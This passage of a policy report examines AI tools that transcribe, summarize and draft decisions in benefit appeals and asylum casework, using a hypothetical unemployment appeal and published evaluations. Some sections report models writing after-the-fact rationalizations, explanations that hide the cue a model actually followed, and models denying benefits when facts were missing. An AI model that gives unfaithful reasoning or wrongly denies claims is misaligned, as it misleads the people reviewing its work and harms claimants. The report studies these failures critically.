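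McNall used AI mainly to summarize the documents. The barrister Brendan McGurk, in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, identifies the tool as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can use through their own secure platform. McNall treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. He wrote that he alone weighed the arguments and framed the order.

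The ruling's use of AI counts as summarizing the record, with a small step toward drafting. "First-draft" suggests that some of the summaries went into the ruling, most likely in the paragraphs that set out each side's position. McNall did not publish the original summaries or report how long he spent checking them, so outsiders cannot test his account of their accuracy. The lawyers who wrote the submissions could at least see whether the ruling described their arguments correctly.

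The order is some evidence that Judge McNall weighed the arguments himself. The taxpayers wanted broad disclosure of HMRC's correspondence, and HMRC opposed the request as a fishing expedition. McNall took what he called a "middle course" and ordered narrower disclosure. He refused the request for HMRC's internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities because they were unlikely to prove any of the facts in dispute.

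He also ordered HMRC to search again for documents it said it had already tried to find, partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. A summary could easily omit that detail, which would make HMRC's assurance that it had searched properly look stronger. Checking a summary therefore has to include looking for omissions as well as confirming that each sentence is true.

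McNall thought the case suitable for AI because it was a self-contained question of case management, the parties' positions were entirely in writing, and there was no hearing. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest or credible. Boyle's appeal has none of these features, because it depends on which witness the referee believes. *VP Evans* therefore supports using AI to summarize written arguments on a procedural point, but offers little support for using it to summarize a contested benefit appeal or draft the decision.

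The judge relied on two official documents. The Senior President of Tribunals' 2024 practice direction encourages judges to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions quickly. Guidance for judges from April 2025 requires any use of AI to be consistent with their duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. That guidance replaced a December 2023 version and, by McGurk's account, added detail on misinformation, bias and the quality of datasets. McNall also cited *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, in which the Upper Tribunal held that it must be clear from a fair reading of a decision that the judge brought independent judgment to it.

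McNall disclosed his use of AI because he thought it appropriate in this case, but he noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a ruling. Other judges could therefore use the same tool this way without telling the parties, so the number of published disclosures would be a poor guide to how common the practice is.

### Comparison of the tools

None of these bodies appears to have published an evaluation comparing a tool's output with the record or with an official's unaided work. The last column describes any other evidence a body has offered.

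| Body and tool | Level of help | Status | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA, toxic-exposure memos | Closest to summarizing the record | In use | None known; VA gives only the time for a manual memo |
| VA, ratings summarization tool | Summarizing the record | Planned | None known |
| VA, AICES agent | Finding documents | Planned | None known |
| Social Security, staff chatbot | Depends on the request | In use | None known |
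| Social Security, policy assistant | Finding documents | In use | None known; an official reports heavy use |
| Social Security, checks on rationales | Outside the four levels, because the official writes first | In development | None known; a forecast of hours saved |
| PBGC, pension plan summaries | Summarizing plan documents | Planned | None known |
| Veterans Review and Appeal Board | Finding documents and summarizing the record | In use, extent unclear | None known |
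| Social Security Tribunal of Canada | Outside the four levels: transcripts, proofreading and translation | In use | None known |
| First-tier Tribunal, *VP Evans* | Summarizing written submissions | Used in one disclosed ruling | None known; the judge checked the summaries himself |

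## Errors when hearings and case files are transcribed and summarized

There are no known evaluations of these errors from benefit agencies or tribunals, so the closest evidence comes from speech research, asylum casework and social care.

### From speech to summary

A speech recognition model converts the recording of a hearing into text and, in many systems, labels who is speaking. A language model then summarizes the text. If the language model works only from the transcript, it cannot correct words that the speech recognition model got wrong.

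Teresa Boyle's appeal, in which the hotel says nobody approved her three missed shifts, could suffer any of these errors:

| Error | At the hearing | In the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Boyle says her father's operation was on the thirteenth | "thirtieth" | The operation seems to come after the absence |
| Invented words | The supervisor pauses to find a document | "I told her no." | He seems to remember refusing |
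| Wrong speaker | The manager says nobody approved the days | The transcript gives the line to Boyle | She seems to admit the hotel's case |
| Lost negation | Boyle says, "He did not tell me it had to be in writing" | "He did tell me it had to be in writing" | She seems to have known the rule |
| Omission | The supervisor denies approval, then concedes he cannot remember the call | "The supervisor denied approving the leave" | His denial seems firm |
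| Changed emphasis | Boyle produces a log of a six-minute call | "Boyle claims that she called" | A documented call looks like a bare assertion |
| Merged events | Boyle gets a warning for lateness in January and later misses three shifts | "Boyle missed three shifts after a warning about attendance" | She seems to have repeated the same offense |

The first three errors usually arise in the transcript and the last three in the summary. A "not" can disappear at either step.

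The lost "not" could decide the case. Boyle would win partly because she did not know that the hotel required written approval. Without that word in the transcript, a draft might read: "The claimant's supervisor told her that leave required written approval. She took three days off without it." This turns an honest misunderstanding into willful disregard of a policy, which is misconduct under *Bundley*. The draft is grammatical and agrees with both the attendance policy and the transcript, so a referee who checks it against the transcript will find support for the false finding.

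This mistake barely changes the word error rate, the standard measure of transcript quality. That rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In a hearing of 8,000 words, the lost "not" raises it by about 0.01 percentage points, as much as a lost "um" does. A low word error rate therefore does not show that an agency's transcripts preserve the facts that decide cases.

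### Words nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) is the best-known study of invented speech. It tested Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, on more than 13,000 audio clips. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech recorded to study aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority. If the same 1 percent applied to each half-minute of a one-hour hearing, the transcript would contain about one invented passage.

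Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts of recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Witnesses at benefit hearings often pause to look for papers, remember dates or wait for an interpreter.

Later researchers isolated the problem by using recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Barański and colleagues (2025) found that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. Much of it was filler, repeated acknowledgments or phrases typical of subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88 percent for the same model on different recordings, which shows how much the result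 depends on the recordings chosen. They reduced this rate to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal signals during transcription, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

Newer speech recognizers also produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognizers did so for between 25.2 and 35.5 percent of noise recordings, compared with 4.5 percent for the researchers' own system. The researchers also assembled the test recordings, so the 4.5 percent figure needs to be confirmed on recordings assembled by someone else.

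These percentages show that silence in a recording is still a risk, but they are not error rates for hearings. Most of a hearing is speech, an agency can cut silent stretches before transcription, and a stray "thank you" rarely matters. Agencies that avoid Whisper may still use models with the same faults, because developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts.

Transcription software may also make more errors with some speakers than with others. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that the Institute, a British research body, raised the possibility of bias against underrepresented accents and speech patterns. The Institute relied on interviews, which can identify the problem but not measure it. An agency could measure it by having people transcribe a sample of its own hearings and comparing the software's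 errors across groups of speakers. The results would matter most in disability appeals, where the condition behind the claim may also affect the claimant's speech.

### Notes of social workers' conversations

In their daily work, social workers already use tools that record a conversation and turn it into an official document, combining transcription and summary. The Institute's report *Scribe and prejudice* drew on 39 interviews about 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, conducted between spring and autumn 2025, according to the advice organization CASCAIDr (2026).

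Parker (2026), one of the Institute's associate directors, wrote in *Scribe and prejudice*, an article on the findings, that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. They had also caught serious errors, from "gibberish" around names to false reports that someone had suicidal thoughts. Some spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. These accounts cover only the errors people noticed, so they can't establish how many remained in the files.

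Parker acknowledges that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. Transcripts of benefit hearings should likewise be compared with a referee's handwritten notes, which also miss things. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, said in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that his staff's records had become more detailed and accurate. He introduced the tool there, so his view is not independent, but he requires staff to edit every note and wants managers to check the results.

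Public acceptance seems to depend on that checking. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers about AI notes in care assessments. Respondents were fairly happy with the software if a human checked its output and strongly disliked it otherwise, according to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. If some checks last only a few minutes, people may be accepting a weaker safeguard than they imagine.

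### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has published the most informative figures on summaries of interviews used to decide claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide asylum claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilot phases in 2024. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 in each. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

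Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it and removed 9 percent for inaccuracies or missing information. With the remaining summaries, officials spent on average 23 minutes, or 32 percent, less time reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Officials logged these times themselves.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed inspection, but it does not show what officials would have done with the faulty 9 percent. Only 26 users of the approved summaries answered the survey, and about six of them (23 percent) were not fully confident in the information.

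The Home Office's AI asylum summary tool went into general use on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Specialists no longer read every summary before it is used. They checked 203 between April and July, and 22 percent failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed again, which is 15 percent of the original 203. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, made these figures public, and they appear in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

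Both rates exceed the pilot's 9 percent, but this does not necessarily mean the tool has become worse, because the specialists appear to have applied a different test. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. After the rollout, the Home Office failed a summary if specialists found it useless for getting oriented in the case or scored it low for factual consistency. They also scored whether it omitted the most important facts, but a low score for that could not make it fail, according to the department's replies to information requests (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*).

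A summary of Boyle's hearing that included only the supervisor's denial could meet that standard, because it would be consistent with his testimony and a specialist might well find it useful for orientation. The 22 percent figure may therefore understate the share of summaries that omit something decisive.

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that the specialists sampled 0.3 percent of all summaries, based on roughly 70,000 cases over four months. The true share is probably a little higher, though still small, because the tool was in general use for only about three of those months. Officials can also report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. So few reports could mean that errors are rare or that officials seldom notice or report them, and the specialists' results support the second explanation.

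Ministers answer that officials must still read all the evidence. Illingworth argues that the summaries save the promised time only to the extent that officials read them instead of the transcripts, since the pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts. This goes a little too far, because a summary can also speed up reading by showing officials what to look for, and some described it as a refresher. But the pilot recorded how long people took, not which pages they read, so the Home Office cannot rule out Illingworth's explanation.

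A spokesperson for the Home Office said in October 2026 that its two asylum tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Both tools run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to the Open Rights Group. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but to find out whether it leaves out fewer decisive facts, evaluators would need a test that can fail a summary for its omissions.

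### Emphasis that varies with the person

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still make one person's needs look smaller than another's. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London local authority. He made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender, so an unbiased model should write about both versions in the same way. Four language models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

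Gender differences were significant in summaries by Google's Gemma but not in those by Meta's Llama 3. Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health, and about 8 percent more about mental health, in the men's summaries than in the women's. It used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "subsequent health complications".

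Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries from the four models, so the differences came mainly from omission. The phrase "health complications" would be damaging in a disability claim, because an adjudicator can't rate the severity of an illness that the summary does not name.

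The study's descriptions were at most 500 words long, far shorter than most benefit files, and both Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024. Rickman did not test whether care workers would have offered women less help. The contrast between two models of similar size and age still shows that an agency cannot rely on a good result from a different model.

A referee could not find this bias by checking individual cases, because "health complications" is accurate and the referee never sees the summary the model would have written for a man with the same illnesses. An agency could test for the bias by repeating Rickman's method on closed files before it introduces a tool.

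### Medical notes written with AI

Some errors enter a case before the agency receives the file. Clinicians increasingly use AI to write appointment notes, and those notes become evidence in disability claims. In April 2026 the Social Security Administration sponsored a National Academies workshop on how AI affects the medical records the agency receives and how it might identify such material and weigh it accurately.

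Under the agency's rules, a small omission can lead to a denial. A claimant must have an impairment that medical signs or laboratory findings can demonstrate. The agency will not establish one from the claimant's description of symptoms, a diagnosis, or a medical opinion alone. For example, a doctor might examine a man with back pain and find weak reflexes in one leg, but the software's note might include only the pain. If no other record contains the finding, his claim could fail at the second step of the five-step evaluation, before the agency assesses what work he can do.

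An invented finding could do as much damage. If the note includes "normal gait" when the doctor never watched the claimant walk, an adjudicator may treat his account of his limitations as inconsistent with the medical evidence. Social Security also looks for evidence over time, so when a clinician's software carries an error from one visit's note into the next, the repetition can look like confirmation.

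Adjudicators often have no way to tell which notes AI wrote. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general chat tools available to staff in the veterans' health system. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical, and the most common clinical uses were drafting notes and summarizing care. The health system had no labels for identifying AI-written notes later. It required a dedicated note-taking tool to be tested before deployment but did not require this for the chat tools, although staff used the chat tools for similar work.

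The inspectors examined only patient care, but veterans' health records are also evidence in disability compensation claims. The department's health leadership broadly accepted the recommendations and has begun changing how staff report AI-related safety problems. With a label, an adjudicator would know to read a note more cautiously but not which sentence is wrong, and the file will rarely include a recording of the appointment.

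### What the remedies catch

Source links connect each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. The Home Office left them out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials said their absence limited the time saved. Links would quickly expose an invented warning, because no document would support it. They help much less with omissions. If the summary says that Boyle's supervisor "denied approving the leave", the link opens a real denial, and the referee would have to keep reading to find his later concession. Links don't help with the lost "not" either, because they lead to the same faulty transcript.

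Software could also use the links to highlight testimony that the summary leaves out, such as the supervisor's concession. In a long hearing, however, most of the transcript would probably be highlighted, so the referee would still have to read nearly all of it. The Home Office pilot did not compare summaries with and without links, so it does not show how many errors the links would help officials catch.

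Keeping the audio allows someone to correct the transcript itself. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada already lets its members compare the two. But people listen again when a sentence looks wrong, and "He did tell me it had to be in writing" looks plausible. Replaying the testimony behind each decisive finding, whether or not anybody doubts it, would be more effective. In Boyle's case, that might mean replaying a few minutes of testimony about the phone call and the written-approval rule.

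The parties are better placed to spot omissions because they know what they said. Boyle would notice the missing "not" at once. Asylum applicants in the United Kingdom can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth found that they never see the summary. The government does not specifically tell them that AI was used. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, denying applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law.

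Letting the parties correct the summary would not catch every error. Boyle may not realize that the supervisor's concession matters legally, so she may not object if the summary omits it. Claimants with limited English or a cognitive disability may struggle to review a summary at all. The hotel would also need a chance to make corrections, and the two sides could disagree about what the summary should include. A short deadline and a rule that corrections must cite the recording would keep the review from becoming a second hearing.

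Agencies can also measure omissions directly. Specialists would listen to a sample of hearings, write down the facts on which each case depends, and only then open the summaries to see which facts are missing. A summary that omitted a decisive fact would fail, however accurate the rest was. Sampling finds faults in the tool but leaves most individual cases unchecked. In those cases, the referee could note the decisive testimony during the hearing, then check the summary against those notes.

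## How the draft is generated and how past rulings shape it

After summarizing the hearing, a drafting tool still needs the law to apply, a format for the decision and a way to reach an outcome. Past rulings can help with all three, and they show how referees deal with absence or notice in practice, which statutes rarely do. But claimants also lose for reasons unrelated to the strength of their cases, and a model may base later drafts on those losses.

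### From instructions to reasons

Nevada's department does not appear to have published its tool's instructions. A typical system of this kind would handle Teresa Boyle's appeal in six steps:

1. **Instructions.** A fixed text tells the model to write an appeal decision, use certain headings and rely only on the record.
2. **Retrieved law.** A search adds the misconduct statute and *Bundley*.
3. **Retrieved rulings.** A second search finds earlier appeals that resemble Boyle's, such as ten about absence without written approval.
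4. **Case summary.** The system adds the testimony and exhibits, in full or condensed, along with any errors from transcription or summarizing.
5. **Outcome.** The model proposes to affirm or reverse the determination.
6. **Reasons.** The model writes findings and reasoning that lead to that outcome.

The first four steps assemble one long text for the model to continue. In that text, only the developers' headings and labels separate the law that binds the referee from earlier rulings that merely illustrate it.

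Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, built a similar system for Chinese criminal judgments. It retrieves statutes and the single most similar past case. One model predicts the charge, prison term and fine by analogy with that case, and another writes the judgment from the facts, the prediction, a template and the past case's full text. The past case therefore influences both the outcome and the writing. The system scored 0.709 for the accuracy of prison terms, against 0.677 for one that retrieved similar material and wrote the judgment directly. An official can also question the short, separate prediction before the system turns it into a persuasive judgment.

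A model given the right law can still miss that the facts are incomplete. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions on unemployment insurance, and withheld at least one fact needed for a decision from 56 percent of them. Four AI systems, given the statutes and the department's guidance through retrieval, answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases correctly but on average identified only 15 percent of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

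More detailed instructions, including one to hold off deciding when facts were missing, raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30 to 90 percent. But they also made it too cautious, and its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent. The researchers also tested a procedure that lists each legal requirement, checks it against the facts and only then allows a decision. It scored 89 percent on both kinds of case. Newer models may do better without the procedure, and real files are messier than scenarios with a fact removed. Still, the procedure would suit appeals well. If nobody asked Boyle whether she knew about the written-approval rule, the referee needs to learn that while there is still time to ask her.

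### Why good reasons may not explain the proposal

When the model proposes the outcome first, that outcome is already in its text as it writes the reasons. It can support a denial with the attendance policy, the January warning and the supervisor's first answer, or a reversal with the telephone log and his concession. A reader could not tell from either draft whether the retrieved rulings had changed the proposed outcome.

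Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer steers the reasoning written to support it. They gave a model general questions with finished answers and had it write the steps between. For each word, they compared the model's uncertainty about what came next with the answer hidden and with the answer visible. In symbols, they averaged

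H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A large difference means that the answer guides the writing closely.

The researchers also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Its reasoning then contained fewer words from the answer, but the answer's measured influence grew. An agency that tells its tool to "reason neutrally" about an outcome it has already proposed might likewise get a draft that only looks more independent. Having the model first write an abstract outline of the steps did reduce the influence. These were small models answering general questions, so the size of the effect in legal drafting is unknown.

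Putting the reasons before the outcome only partly solves the problem. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model's answer is settled before its written reasoning begins. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an older experiment in which researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

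The stated reasons may still be right. People also justify conclusions after reaching them, and a referee can check a draft's reasons against the record however they were produced. The danger is in close cases, where the record would support reasonable arguments for either side. The referee could find every sentence of the draft sound and still not know that the model would have recommended the opposite if given different past rulings.

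### Three routes into the draft

Past rulings can shape a draft through fine-tuning, through retrieval, or as examples that developers include in the instructions for every case. An agency can combine all three methods.

| Route | What the draft can copy | How to remove a bad ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on thousands of rulings | Outcome rates, standard phrases, habits of describing credibility, law in force when the rulings were written | Retrain the model without it |
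| Retrieval of similar rulings | The outcomes, reasoning and wording of those rulings, including superseded law | Delete it from the collection |
| Model texts in the instructions | The samples' structure and phrases, their credibility language and outdated law, and possibly their outcomes | Replace the sample |

Fine-tuning quickly teaches a model the style of past rulings. Wu and colleagues report that training a small model on about 2,000 judgments raised its score for matching the wording of real judgment sections from 0.54 to 0.72, but raised its prison-term score only from 0.64 to 0.67. Sounding like an experienced referee is therefore weak evidence that a draft reaches the right outcome.

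Standard phrases are easy to learn because rulings repeat them so often. In *JuDGE*, the benchmark that supplied those judgments, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) could identify the sections of 98 percent of Chinese judgments by searching for formulas such as "this court finds". Most formulas are harmless, but those about credibility are not. "The claimant's testimony was self-serving and uncorroborated" may have been a fair description of someone who brought no documents. In a draft about Boyle, who brought a telephone log, it would be a credibility judgment that no person had made.

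Of the ways past rulings can shape a draft, model texts are the easiest to inspect, because staff can read three samples in an afternoon. But the same samples accompany every request, so if all of them are denials, they may slightly bias every draft toward denial. The agency could reduce this bias by including samples of both outcomes.

Superseded law can enter a draft by any of these three routes. When staff replace an amended statute in the collection, the reasoning in earlier rulings still relies on the old version. Models also have trouble choosing between versions they can tell apart. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), models identified which version of a statute a provision came from 88 to 100 percent of the time, but did much worse at applying the old version to cases it governed. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used 312 questions on German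 law to test for this error and for the use of rules that lawmakers had since replaced. They recommend that the system find the date of the facts and retrieve only the law in force then.

Court decisions are harder to filter because a ruling can change what a statute means without changing its text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval systems still lack a settled way to represent such changes. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse with older cases, even though the opinions it used explicitly overruled earlier ones. A referee's ruling from before *Bundley* might treat any unauthorized absence as misconduct and still be the closest textual match to Boyle's appeal. At a minimum, staff should mark each ruling with its date and any later reversal by the Board or a court.

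### Eight denials out of ten

Suppose the search for Boyle's appeal returns ten rulings about hotel and casino workers who missed shifts without written approval. Eight are denials. In five of those, the claimant missed the hearing, so the referee heard only the employer. In the other three, the claimant attended without a representative and did not know to bring telephone records. The two successful claimants had lawyers, who produced the records.

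The search ranks rulings by how similar they are to Boyle's case, and all ten share the same kind of job, missed shifts and policy. Most of these claimants lost because they did not appear, which may be stated in only one line near the top of the ruling. A model that follows the general pattern will tend to draft a denial. It might write, "The claimant did not establish that she had approval for her absence. Her testimony was not supported by credible evidence."

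Those sentences fit the eight denials but not Boyle, who attended and produced her telephone log. The first sentence also starts with what Boyle failed to prove, although *Bundley* requires the employer to prove misconduct. Boyle's case is closer to those of the two claimants who documented their calls, both of whom won. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but the 80 percent denial rate comes mostly from claimants who were absent or unprepared.

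No published study appears to have tested whether models that draft benefit or appeal decisions copy past outcomes in this way. Afane and colleagues used unemployment cases, but their test was about missing facts. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of copying, and it covers refunds, warranties and insurance claims. The researchers gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases, then changed either the past cases' recorded decisions or their facts while keeping the request the same.

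In tests on policies paraphrased from real ones, switching the recorded decisions in past cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna when the past cases were near-copies of the request. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions recorded, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about as large for requests that human reviewers would have approved, so it was not simply a correction of generous decisions.

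The outcomes of the eight denials could pull Boyle's draft toward denial, while their weak evidence might make her log stand out. In the experiment, the outcomes had more influence when these effects conflicted. DeepSeek approved 55 percent of requests when given no past cases and 29 percent when given three correctly recorded denials.

The effect in a real appeal could be much smaller. When the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points, and the true figure could be close to zero. On requests that were mostly not close calls, switching the decisions moved its approval rate by about 4 points. An agency's search would also usually return cases with a mix of outcomes. However, a search engine is meant to find near-copies, and contested appeals are often close calls.

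Yao and colleagues also had a model re-decide each past case from its facts before showing it. This seems to have removed most of the distortion caused by wrongly recorded decisions, although it missed their target for the main measure. The method would not help Boyle, because all eight denials may be correct on their own records. A better remedy would be for staff to record whether each claimant attended, had a representative and submitted documents, so that the search can match on those facts or leave out cases decided without the claimant.

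### How far past outcomes reflect merit

The retrieval example is invented, but past outcomes do vary with more than the strength of the claim. The best evidence comes from Social Security disability hearings, because the agency generally assigns cases to judges at random. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, analyzed decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. It estimated that a typical claim had a 42 percent chance of success before a judge at the 5th percentile for how often they allowed benefits, and an 88 percent chance before one at the 95th. The estimate holds constant the claimant's age, impairment and hearing office, among other factors.

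Because cases were randomly assigned, much of the 46-point difference probably came from the judges. Random assignment can't show which judges were right, and GAO had no measure of how severe each impairment was. In the year to July 2026, approval rates still ranged from 8.6 to 98.2 percent among judges with at least 50 decisions, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*. Those rates aren't adjusted for differences between caseloads, so they are weaker evidence of how much judges differ than GAO's estimate is.

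GAO also found that the odds of success were 2.9 times as high for claimants with a representative as for those without one. Part of the difference probably arises because representatives usually earn a fee only if they win, and so prefer strong cases. Part may arise because represented claimants have more complete files. A model that learned to associate representation with success would not separate these effects, and would put an unrepresented claimant with good evidence at a disadvantage.

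GAO's 2023 report on racial and ethnic disparities found that VA approved 61 percent of initial disability claims from Black veterans and 75 percent from White veterans from fiscal years 2010 to 2020. The gap was wider, at 21 points, among claims listing fewer than eight conditions. The overall gap had narrowed to 9 points by 2020. GAO did not adjust the approval rates for the evidence in each claim, and it cautioned that a difference does not mean VA decided claims wrongly. VA had not comprehensively studied the causes, so these figures do not establish whether claims processors were biased.

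Unemployment insurance has a gap of similar size with a better-understood cause. *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff, 2022) found that benefits replaced an 18.3 percent smaller share of earnings for Black claimants than for White claimants. Their summary for Equitable Growth, *New research shows that differences in state Unemployment Insurance rules cause inequity*, gives the shares as 29 and 36 percent of wages. Differences in work history accounted for about 10 points of the 18.3 percent gap, and differences between states' rules for about 8. After accounting for both, no gap remained, so the study offers no evidence that officials treated Black and White claimants with the same history differently under the same rules. A tool that reproduced this pattern within one state would mostly be applying that state's law.

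People who never claim benefits leave no ruling to learn from. *Racial Inequality in Unemployment Insurance Receipt and Take-Up* found that Black workers who left a job were 24 percent less likely than White workers to receive benefits, mainly because fewer of those who were probably eligible claimed them. Both unemployment studies concern claims rather than appeals, so they are a reason to check a collection of appeal decisions for similar patterns but don't prove that it contains them.

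### When drafts become training data

Once a referee signs a draft, the ruling can join the collection that shapes later drafts. Nevada DETR called this a "virtuous cycle", and it can be one. If referees keep correcting drafts that ignore telephone records, the corrected rulings give the system better examples.

The same loop can reinforce a mistake. Imagine a collection of 1,000 rulings on absence, of which 600 are denials. Another 1,000 similar appeals arrive the next year, and referees working alone would again deny 600. With the tool, they also sign drafts denying 50 close cases that they would not have denied on their own. The collection now has 1,250 denials among 2,000 rulings, so the denial rate has risen from 60 to 62.5 percent although the claimants' cases were no weaker. Whether it continues to rise depends on how closely the drafts follow the collection and how often referees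 correct them.

A referee who leaves a draft unedited may have agreed with it after careful study, or may have been too busy to study it carefully. A system that learns from final rulings counts both as approval, so it may treat the model's own earlier output as a referee's independent view.

An agency could break the feedback loop between AI drafts and later rulings by labeling every ruling that began as an AI draft. It would then keep those rulings out of training and retrieval unless the referee had recorded an outcome before opening the draft. It could also have referees decide a random share of appeals without the tool. If denials rose only among the appeals with drafts, the tool would be the likely cause.

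### Consistency or copied error

The best argument for using past rulings is that referees working alone are also inconsistent. A disability claimant whose chance of success depends on a random assignment has good reason to want more consistency. A shared tool that listed the same legal questions in every case might bring the strictest and most lenient adjudicators closer together. Agencies also have other ways to narrow the gap. The estimated range between disability judges fell from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, which officials attributed partly to quality reviews and training. GAO could not tell whether the change was statistically significant.

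But a narrower range does not show that decisions have improved, because referees would also agree more often if they all signed drafts that undervalued unrepresented claimants. An agency can test for this kind of bias by applying Rickman's method to drafts, changing one thing in a closed case and running the tool again.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method to find out why models behave as they do. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables and left the arithmetic alone, it made the mistake once in 30. The names had misled it. For Boyle's appeal, the changes might be these:

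| Change | Draft that follows the evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the outcomes recorded for the ten retrieved rulings | Same recommendation | The recommendation reverses too |
| State that Boyle has no lawyer | Same recommendation | More denials |
| Give her a name more common in another racial group | Same recommendation | More denials for one group |
| Remove the telephone log | Weaker case for Boyle | No change |

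The first test works only for rulings that do not bind the referee, because a binding precedent should affect the outcome. Each version also needs to be run many times, since a model can give different answers to the same request. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on court cases, distinguishes three results that agencies might confuse. A tool is inconsistent if irrelevant changes alter its answers in no particular direction, and biased if they systematically shift the answers in one direction. It can also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

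A tool that denied every appeal would fail the telephone log test but pass the other three. This is the test an agency is most likely to leave out, because it doesn't look like a test of fairness. A tool that responds to the log may still give it too little weight, so the agency would also need experienced referees to decide the same closed cases without seeing a draft.

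## Rulings drafted by staff and from templates before AI

Long before language models existed, adjudicators signed rulings that other people had written. Staff write disability decisions for Social Security judges, attorneys write for judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and trial judges sometimes copy the winning side's text. Courts have mostly tolerated these practices, so an agency can argue that an AI drafting tool merely replaces one drafter with another. Whether that argument holds depends on how closely the adjudicator directs the drafter, which varies considerably.

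### Instructions to Social Security's writers

A Social Security administrative law judge hears a case, decides it and then sends instructions to a decision writer. The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2019) listed the writers as paralegals, customer service specialists and attorneys. A writer may work in a different office and usually has not attended the hearing, so the judge's instructions have to include an assessment of the evidence.

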